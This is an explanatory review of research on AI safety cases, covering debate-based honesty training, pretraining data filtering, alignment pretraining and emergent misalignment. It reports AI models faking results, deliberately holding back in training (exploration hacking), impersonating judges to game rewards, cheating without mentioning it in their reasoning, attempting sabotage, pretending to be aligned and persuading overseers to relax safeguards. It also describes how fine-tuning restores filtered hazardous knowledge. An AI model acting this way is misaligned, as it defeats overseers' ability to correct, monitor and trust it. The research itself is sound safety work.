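*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) makes a related argument about a model that only predicts. It argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous model by chance if two conditions hold. Training must not directly reward the model for what its predictions cause after deployment, and harm must require many coordinated departures from accurate prediction. Because of the second condition, the argument does not cover harms that a single bad prediction could cause.

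Baum (2026) argues in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that alignment training selects for conditional compliance and cannot instil norms. If so, Anthropic's assumption about generalisation is doubtful, because a conditionally compliant model could behave well throughout training but differently in use. Experiments that change one training stage and measure the effect of another can test that assumption.

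### The debate game

The second sketch relies on training designed to reward honesty even when people cannot judge the answers themselves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and concerns a hypothetical, slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

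Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and divide their argument into four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in a debate game.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during deployment, because training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

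In the original version of debate, one AI divides a claim into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to attack. They repeat this until the remaining dispute is small enough for a human judge to settle. The judge's verdict determines both AIs' rewards.

A dishonest debater can exploit these rules with what is called an obfuscated argument. For example, a number may be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because none of ten ranges contains a factor. Its opponent knows that at least one range contains a factor but can't tell which, so it cannot win.

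*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each, and Alice chooses one whose estimate she thinks is too high or too low. She gains or loses depending on how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she was right about the direction.

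Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither player knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true and still reject Alice's conclusion by saying that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a claim at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Her average gain is zero, so the confusing argument gives her no advantage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, near the equilibrium of this game, Alice answers almost every question correctly. The two main conditions are that Alice can answer the smaller questions and that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only small effects on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, they remain a majority unless a quarter of them are wrong. Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat false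 arguments, but Alice may be unable to win with some true ones.

Buhl and colleagues wrote the sketch before this proof was public and said that a real case would need such a proof. An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. The bound on Bob's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim he must estimate at once, so the method is practical only if Alice divides each problem into a few parts.

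The second claim also needs good judges. Buhl and colleagues expect a model to simulate the human judge, and they worry most about systematic errors, since random ones should average out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that replacing the human judge with a model is risky. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued most persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs, which gives some support to the idea that honesty is a winning strategy.

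Even correct answers may not be enough, because a debater can often win with many different true arguments and may choose among them for a hidden purpose (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*). In their model of an earlier debate protocol, a debater can slip information into the transcript without changing the verdict, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A research agent could likewise report only true results and still steer its readers away from a promising line of work. Buhl and colleagues admit that debate might miss statements that are true but subtly misleading.

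### Whether training finds near-optimal play

The proof concerns an equilibrium, in which neither player could do noticeably better by changing its policy. Buhl and colleagues need to show that a suitable pair of players exists with realistic resources, that training has settled, and that it has not settled on a mediocre way of playing. A proof can establish the first point, and diminishing returns from further training are evidence for the second. Ruling out mediocre play is much harder. The best evidence they offer is that computers can efficiently solve small games of this type, with every strategy listed in a table. They acknowledge that this leaves a lot of doubt about neural networks.

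Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and more than halfway through training nearly every answer contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. When a second player criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers, which the debate setting assumes developers do not have, raised accuracy to 77.3%.

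After about 40% of the training, neither player clearly improved against slightly earlier or later versions of its opponent. This is fairly good evidence that training had settled, but it settled short of what the model could achieve, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why. They also had to limit the critic to 150 words, because without a limit it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. They think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

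This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but it only weakly supports the safety case. The main experiment's game had one round of criticism, without Bob's probability estimates or the repeated division into smaller claims. Mathematics also has clear answers, whereas a research agent often has to judge which experiment is worth running.

### Errors, and training that never stops

A model that performs well in training may behave differently in deployment, either because the questions have changed or because it was only pretending. Buhl and colleagues' sketch therefore has developers continue training throughout deployment. Every answer and action goes through debate, and the developers update the model at regular intervals using the same reward as before. They also train a separate checker and accept a finished paper only if it passes several debates in a row. This makes deployment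 another training stage, so the developers cannot just verify one final set of weights.

Continued training limits the damage from drift without removing all errors. Compared with a perfectly aligned system, the total loss is at most on the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most damage one decision can do, k is the delay before retraining, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first term is the damage from drift, which becomes small per decision as T grows. The second is the damage from the remaining errors, which grows in proportion to T. With one error per thousand decisions, a million decisions contain about a thousand errors however often the developers retrain.

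The fourth claim therefore depends on a setting in which a few errors cannot do much harm. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as damaging as possible and ask how many the agent would need to sabotage a paper. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, averages one error per 1,000 actions, and needs ten errors to succeed. If errors occur independently, it will make ten or more in about one run in nine million. But an agent that made ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others would have the same average error rate. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for runs to coordinate such a pattern, although copies of the same model could still respond to the same cue.

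In the forum discussion of *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a co-author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest. The safeguards might not hold, because the agent could persuade its overseers to relax them or interfere with its own retraining. If a single error could be catastrophic, as with some more powerful systems, the third and fourth claims fail.

### If the base model holds back

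Buhl and colleagues expect debate training to make the model honest, whereas Anthropic assumes that the base model already is. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this expectation when they instructed players to mislead the judge. Training overrode the instruction to give wrong answers, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than a tendency the model has learned.

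The debate argument does make other interface assumptions about the base model:

- It has enough latent knowledge and skill to learn to find and defend correct answers.
- It does not deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking.
- It is not capable enough to manipulate how training changes its own weights.

The simulated judge is also a model, and it must not misrepresent human judgement or collude with the debaters. If the judge and the debaters came from the same base model, a flaw from pretraining could affect them all.

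Exploration hacking is the most troubling of these. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries. If a model knows a powerful counterargument but never uses it, training cannot make it more common. Supposing that a base model does this has a different effect on each claim:

| Claim | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Training has reached near-optimal play. | It fails. Training has found only the best of the strategies that the model tried. |
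| Near-optimal play gives mostly correct answers. | It remains true of the game but no longer applies to this model. |
| The error rate stays low in deployment. | It fails. There may be no low rate to preserve, and retraining cannot reward strategies that the model still avoids. |
| The setting tolerates the stated error rate. | It remains true of that rate, but the model's actual rate may be higher. |

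Two of the four claims still hold, but they no longer support the conclusion that the agent is safe. The fault could also go unnoticed, because a model that consistently avoids certain strategies will appear to have finished learning.

Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards, but they admit that nobody knows how to get robust ones. One of their ideas is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not holding back.

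Jang, Falck and colleagues showed in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that the problem is at least possible. They fine-tuned models to underperform selectively. These models then resisted reinforcement learning meant to draw out their skills in biosecurity and AI research, while still doing well on related tasks. Current frontier models also sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. Jang and colleagues trained the resistant models to behave this way, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary pretraining produces the same behaviour.

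A commenter in the forum discussion objected that a general solution to exploration hacking would be nearly as hard as alignment. Developers would have to make a model reveal anything it knew that they could check, even a secret password that trial and error would never find. This objection is strong against a guarantee that covers every possible model, but weaker for the case Buhl and colleagues chose, a slightly superhuman agent with a narrow set of research tasks.

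### Whether companies will finish such cases in time

Anthropic concedes that none of its sketches fully deals with sabotage, and Buhl and colleagues say their argument is not strong with current techniques. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), put the chance that companies would produce high-assurance cases in time at under 20%. His estimate assumes that within four years they build and use AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He defines a high-assurance case as an auditable argument that the company's total existential risk, over its lifetime, is below about 0.25%.

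Greenblatt gives two main technical reasons. The company would need to protect its model weights from the most capable states, which he doubts any company can do in four years without crippling its own work. It would also have to rule out scheming. Even if the evidence turned out quite favourable, which he considers unlikely, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to only about 3%. Reaching 0.25% would take a further twelvefold reduction. Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work, but the most useful of them would need safety cases of their own.

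He also doubts that companies would wait. A pause of many years would destroy a company's competitive position unless governments or a wider agreement imposed it on everyone. He often would not want a relatively responsible company to pause alone, because the company could use its models to reduce the risks from others. Greenblatt's numbers are personal judgements, and he says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on prior beliefs. His point about security is harder to dismiss, because even perfect versions of both sketches would cover only the model's behaviour, and somebody could still steal the model.

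People who write sketches mostly defend them as research plans. UK AISI began this work well before full cases were possible, to find out what evidence those cases would need and which problems to work on first. It prefers detailed sketches, even if the details are guesses, because readers can find flaws in them more easily. Pfau (2025) adds in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that a sketch breaks one large claim into problems that different people can work on in parallel. Feakins and colleagues are less convinced that this research follows established safety practice.

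The record since 2025 gives this defence some support. Researchers have corrected the proof for the debate game, trained a capable model through a simpler form of debate, and built models that hold back, as Buhl and colleagues had asked. Some of this might have happened anyway. Greenblatt's own test for such work is whether it could produce clear evidence of danger or help developers choose better methods, since a company may carry on despite a failed safety case. Jang and colleagues' experiment passes that test, and Anthropic's scratchpad experiment would pass if someone ran it and found that deception was advantageous.

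## Filtering pretraining data as a safety claim about the base model

Anthropic's sketch left one claim unsupported, that the base model is not deceptive before fine-tuning. Researchers have better evidence for the claim that a base model lacks certain dangerous knowledge. A developer can remove texts about biological weapons from the pretraining data, and a model that never read them should be less able to help someone make one. This is an argument from inability, the kind that Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to use. It looks well suited to a component-wise case (a safety case for one stage), because the pretraining team could establish the claim by itself and later teams could rely on it.

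### How a filter decides what to remove

The most thorough public test comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments), using the full data for some models and filtered versions for others. Real weapons information would have been dangerous to work with, so the filter targeted a proxy, biology that is related to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

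The full filter has two steps. A program first searches each document for terms on a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the proxy topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the data. About 92% of documents pass this way, and the search takes almost no computing power. A small classifier, a model trained to sort documents into categories, then reads the rest and removes those it classifies as being about the proxy topics. This second step keeps harmless documents that happen to mention pathogens. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

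The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught. This removed 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in the last 50 billion tokens, a phase in which developers use higher-quality and more specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier in this last phase and removed 4.96% of the phase's documents. O'Brien and colleagues replaced what they removed, so every model trained on the same amount of text.

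In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared six ways of spotting documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They chose a small fine-tuned model that scores each document for harmfulness, and removed every document above a threshold. A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had done slightly better on test documents but cost too much to run on the whole data set. When they added it as a second check after the small classifier, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about the hazardous topics than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble real pretraining text. A classifier's good test score is therefore weak evidence that it will remove the right documents, so the developer has to train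 a model on the filtered data and test what it knows.

### What the filtered models no longer know

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on the proxy topics. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

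On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, suppressed the knowledge slightly better on that version. The filtered models showed no net loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense. An attempt to also teach the models false biology failed and often raised their scores on the proxy topics.

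Anthropic's filtering had a much smaller effect. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where random guessing would again score 25%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly, and results in mathematics were noisy. Since even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, the test could not have shown a large drop. The result supports the claim that filtering reduces hazardous knowledge, but a safety case based on inability must show that too little remains to matter. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized and do not give the share of data they removed, so readers cannot tell whether the model, the filter or the threshold explains the weaker result.

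### How much fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

A model can fail a knowledge test because it never learned the material or because later training suppressed what it had learned. Fine-tuning helps distinguish these cases, since a model that had already learned the material will usually recover it quickly. Most safeguards added in post-training fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the proxy topics. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the knowledge missing from the filtered models. An attack on the models' internal activity was more successful, raising multiple-choice scores by a surprising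 amount, but it failed on the harder version of the test, so it may have taught the models to exploit the answer options.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and the whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Good text may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous text would take more expertise to assemble. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

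Filtering was much less durable in other experiments. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, using medicine as the proxy for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents that were most strongly medical, which made up 20% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each filtered model on medical papers until it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens, about one three-thousandth of the text that O'Brien and colleagues used.

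The two figures are not directly comparable. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, before it can answer many medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered comparison model was also trained on only about 20 billion tokens, so it was probably easier to match. These differences may explain much of the gap, but nobody appears to have run both tests on the same models. Until someone does, a safety case that cites resistance to 300 million tokens should specify which test produced that figure.

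Glarou and Jaggi also tried to improve on filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, which is about 20 times as many as with filtering alone but still only 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

Scale seems to help filtering in one respect and hurt it in another. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, again with medicine as the proxy. They removed individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from short passages in documents about something else. The early language model GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from scraps quoted in English pages. Their largest token-filtered model predicted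 medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

But larger models also needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to their pretraining compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing a standard method for removing knowledge after training, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as much. The document filtering result is far below the tenfold advantage O'Brien and colleagues found, although the measures again differ.

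No published experiment settles what filtering does in a frontier model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unknown whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need ever more thorough filters. The largest model in the open experiments has 6.9 billion parameters, and the hypothetical model in Buhl and colleagues' sketch has about 145 times as many. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication at that scale. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that most academic and nonprofit groups cannot afford such work, while the companies that can are "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining.

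### From the filter to the released model

A complete argument from filtering would run roughly as follows. Only the first two claims are about pretraining alone.

1. The filter removed nearly all the hazardous material from the pretraining data.
2. The base model lacks the hazardous knowledge and cannot work it out from what it did read.
3. The developer's later training does not supply the knowledge. *This depends on all new data, including data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.*
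4. The model does not find the knowledge while it works. *This depends on which search and retrieval tools the developer or the user connects.*
5. Users do not supply the knowledge in the prompt. *This depends on who uses the model and what they already have.*
6. Nobody restores the knowledge by fine-tuning. *This depends on whether outsiders can change the weights, and on how much relevant text they can collect.*
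7. The released model therefore cannot give the help. *This depends on all the claims above.*

The second claim could fail even if the filter worked perfectly. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* with invented drug effects. Their filter kept statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure", which patients need to know, and removed statements that started from the harm and named a drug to cause it. After fine-tuning, the small model they trained on the filtered data refused direct requests for harmful drugs, but it could still work backwards from a harm to a drug that causes it. When an attacker wrote the first word of its answer, it gave harmful help 30.6% of the time. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the rate was 43.2%.

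Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. The problem is unusually easy for the model in this artificial world because it only has to reverse a single fact, while making a weapon takes many steps and a good deal of practical skill. But frontier models are much better at combining facts than the 135-million-parameter model in this experiment.

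New training data can undermine the third claim without anyone intending it. In *Deep Ignorance*, the word list flagged a slightly larger share of the specialised text used near the end of training than of the ordinary web text used before it. A developer who filters the web text and then fine-tunes on unfiltered biology papers may put back much of what the filter removed. Reinforcement learning can also expose a model to papers that the filter removed, if the model practises scientific tasks with a search tool. The test with Wikipedia text suggests that training on ordinary, unrelated text is safe, but it provides little evidence about training on science.

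The clearest weakness of filtering is that a model can still use the removed information if a search tool or prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

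They point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model may add little. This is a fair reply when one abstract contains the answer, but it is less convincing when someone has to find, understand and combine dozens of papers, since a capable model can save a novice most of that work.

Fine-tuning matters most for models whose weights are public. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse to fine-tune the model on hazardous text, but it loses this control if someone steals the weights. The sixth claim therefore relies on the further claim that nobody will steal them at any later stage of the run.

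### Whether the pretraining claim can stand alone

The best argument for treating filtering as a separate component is that its effect stays with the weights. A stolen or published copy is beyond the company's monitoring and bans, but it still lacks whatever the base model never learned. A developer can also test a base model for hazardous knowledge before deciding how to fine-tune or sell it, and keep the results as evidence.

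Outsiders can check part of this claim. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, so other researchers can repeat the attacks, but as a precaution they withheld the documents they had filtered out. Outsiders usually have less information about commercial models. OpenAI, for example, said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of an open-weight model it released in 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none of the companies that mentioned such filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. A reviewer of a safety case would need those details.

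The objection is that the same base model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Suppose one company offers a filtered model as a chatbot without tools, and another publishes the same weights with software that searches the scientific literature. Both companies have the same evidence about pretraining, but the second has much less reason to believe that its model cannot help someone cause harm. This dependence on the product can also make a filter useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge for trusted researchers and withhold the database from everyone else.

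Filtering also affects how well later stages work. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained with document filtering generalised poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained without the medical tokens learned the distinction well, and refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Both filters targeted the same knowledge, and a test of medical knowledge alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

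Anthropic warns that some capabilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. Hacking is a likely example, because people who defend computer systems need to know how attacks work. Filtering may therefore do little to prevent break-ins like those of 2026.

The objection defeats the final claim on the list if filtering is its only support, but it does not defeat the narrower claim about the base model if that claim has explicit limits. A pretraining team could promise that the model will score no better than a stated level on a particular test, without access to outside documents and after fine-tuning on up to a stated amount of relevant text. This resembles the guarantees in Kelly's modular safety cases. A team that wants to add a search tool could see that the promise no longer covers its product. The amount of text is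 hard to choose because the published figures for document filtering range from 0.1 million to 300 million tokens, depending on the experiment.

### Training a base model to expect good behaviour

Filtering seems to work less well on a model's dispositions than on its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not general tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. In earlier research, models trained on data with less toxicity were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. Researchers who want to change dispositions have therefore both added and removed text.

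Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on the writing about AI in its training data. Much of that writing, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model acting as an AI assistant might imitate them. Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

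In the test, each base model played the role of an AI assistant choosing between two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developer's goals or to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents.

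| What the base model read | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Data without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary data plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary data plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are better evidence than the main set, which had about 2,800 aligned stories written for each question. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions suggests that the model learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. But the same language model wrote every question, all in the same two-option format. The test measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what the model would do in a long task with tools.

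Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which was supervised fine-tuning on about two million conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with text about aligned AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary data. The effect of pretraining survived this amount of later training.

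The model trained on text about misaligned AI was the worst of the four base models on the main questions, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues think that exposure to bad behaviour in pretraining may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. A reviewer who chose between these two base models by their scores would have picked the one that did worse after post-training. A safety case that ranks base models by their dispositions therefore needs evidence that later training preserves the ranking.

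Developers may be able to add the aligned stories to an existing base model, which would be much cheaper than repeating the whole of pretraining. A model given the stories only in the last 1% of its training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for one given them throughout. Average scores on seven capability tests fell by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

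These results are relevant to the assumption Anthropic's sketch left open, but do not establish it. Even a base model that chooses the misaligned action only 6% of the time could be deceptive when it monitors other models. Tice and colleagues also did not try reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which frontier developers now use heavily.

Li and colleagues tried to make the base model monitor its own writing. In their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, a small classifier labels each passage of about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and a program inserts the label into the pretraining text. The text ends after any passage labeled unsafe. The model learns to write these labels as it generates text, so it should stop when its own answer becomes harmful. In the artificial drug world, this cut harmful answers to 7.6% when the attacker wrote the start of the answer and to 2.2%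 after harmless fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy on safe questions.

Their main experiment used models with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text. They compared the method with standard pretraining followed by safety training, and with SafeLM, an earlier model whose developers had filtered and rewritten its pretraining data. All three models refused almost every direct request for harmful help. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model with reflections complied with 7% of harmful requests, while the other two complied with more than 75%. Li and colleagues also trained a model that learned to write reflections only in post-training. It lost this behavior faster under harmful fine-tuning, which is good evidence that pretraining had an effect of its own. The advantage over standard training held for models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

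For the 7% figure, Li and colleagues assumed that the company running the model mixes a few of its own safety examples into any user's fine-tuning data and makes the model begin each answer with a reflection. Without these two measures, compliance was 79.5% instead of 7% after harmful fine-tuning, and about 21% instead of zero after harmless fine-tuning. The method also requires supervised fine-tuning to use the same reflections. A safety case would therefore be wrong to cite the 7% figure as a property of the base model, because the figure also depends on how the model is fine-tuned and run.

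Harmless fine-tuning had unintentionally weakened this safeguard. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that their aligned stories did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on a narrow set of bad examples.

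## Experiments in which one training stage changed the effect of another

In emergent misalignment, a model that learns to misbehave on one narrow task also misbehaves on unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that did not involve code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

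Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure code, and the other learned from the same insecure code, but with users who had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard tests. The misaligned model therefore probably learned something about the kind of assistant that gives insecure code to a user who did not ask for it.

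A safety case for this fine-tuning alone would fail even though every training example was about programming. It would wrongly make the interface assumption that narrow training doesn't change the rest of the behaviour the model learned in earlier stages.

### From cheating at code to wider misbehaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, tested whether bad behaviour also spreads when a model picks it up during reinforcement learning, rather than from deliberately bad examples like those Betley and colleagues used. The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it a few ways to cheat on programming tasks, which is a form of reward hacking. In one version, the model learned about the cheats from synthetic documents written to resemble pretraining data, and in another, the prompt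 described them. Training on the documents did not by itself raise the model's misalignment scores.

The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where cheating could earn a high reward. It learned to cheat, and in unrelated tests it also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Anthropic then applied safety training with ordinary chat prompts, which restored good behaviour in tests that resembled chats. The model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which it works with tools over many steps.

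Two interface assumptions failed here. A reviewer of the first stage could have tested the model after training on the documents, found no misalignment, and assumed that it was safe to use in the next stage. The team running reinforcement learning could have assumed that later safety training would remove any misalignment that resulted.

Anthropic found three changes that worked: preventing the cheating, making the later safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model in its reinforcement-learning instructions that cheating is acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but it misbehaves much less elsewhere, perhaps because cheating with permission does not teach it to defy its instructions. Inoculation prompting takes place entirely within the reinforcement-learning stage, so one team could adopt it and include the evidence in its own safety case.

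Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of UK AISI rebuilt it with public models and tasks in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. Olmo's developers publish versions from each stage of training, so the experiment could start from Olmo models that had not had post-training. The GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training.

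Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models, first on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three cheats, then on 100,000 instruction-following examples, and finally by reinforcement learning on programming problems that allowed those cheats. They ran the last stage twice per model. When the documents were the only hint, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most settings.

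The broader misbehaviour was much less consistent. The misalignment score is an average over six tests, and the highest score in the runs that used only the documents was 12.8%, in one of the 7-billion-parameter runs. That model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts at one test, which accounts for almost 11 of the 12.8 points. It also became more misaligned when trained on versions of the tasks without the cheats, so it is unclear how much the cheating contributed. The 32-billion-parameter model scored only about 6%, but this was a statistically significant increase over its score when trained on the tasks without the cheats. In a further set of runs, which mistakenly combined the documents with the hints, three models became more misaligned and the largest GPT-OSS model became less so.

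The documents also raised misalignment in the larger Olmo model and the larger GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning, which differs from the effect Anthropic reported. One possible reason for the difference is that UK AISI trained on undiluted documents, whereas Anthropic also tried mixing them with ordinary pretraining text. The reproduction is good evidence that reward hacking is easy to teach, but weak evidence that broad misalignment usually follows.

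Developers often add a penalty during reinforcement learning that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. Golechha and colleagues also found that with a higher penalty, models more often tried to solve the problem honestly in their written reasoning and then cheated without mentioning it. A safety case for internal deployment that relies on monitoring the model's reasoning therefore depends on the size of this penalty, which another team chose at an earlier stage.

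### Repairs that hold only on the standard tests

Anthropic's safety training had worked in some contexts and failed in others. Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern after applying several proposed remedies for emergent misalignment. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers per question. They repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the bad training data.

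In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. In others, they trained models on insecure code mixed with good chat answers, or on the insecure code first and the good answers afterwards. They also retested the models trained on examples in which the user requested insecure code for teaching.

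| Training | Misaligned answers to the standard questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question that mentioned a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good answers | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when asked to answer in a code format |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good answers | Near zero | 0.41% when asked to answer in a code format |
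| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the prompt mentioned a class |

The third row is fairly encouraging, since good training after the bad training removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even when the cue was present. Mixing the same kinds of data was much less effective, although the two methods looked equally good on the standard questions.

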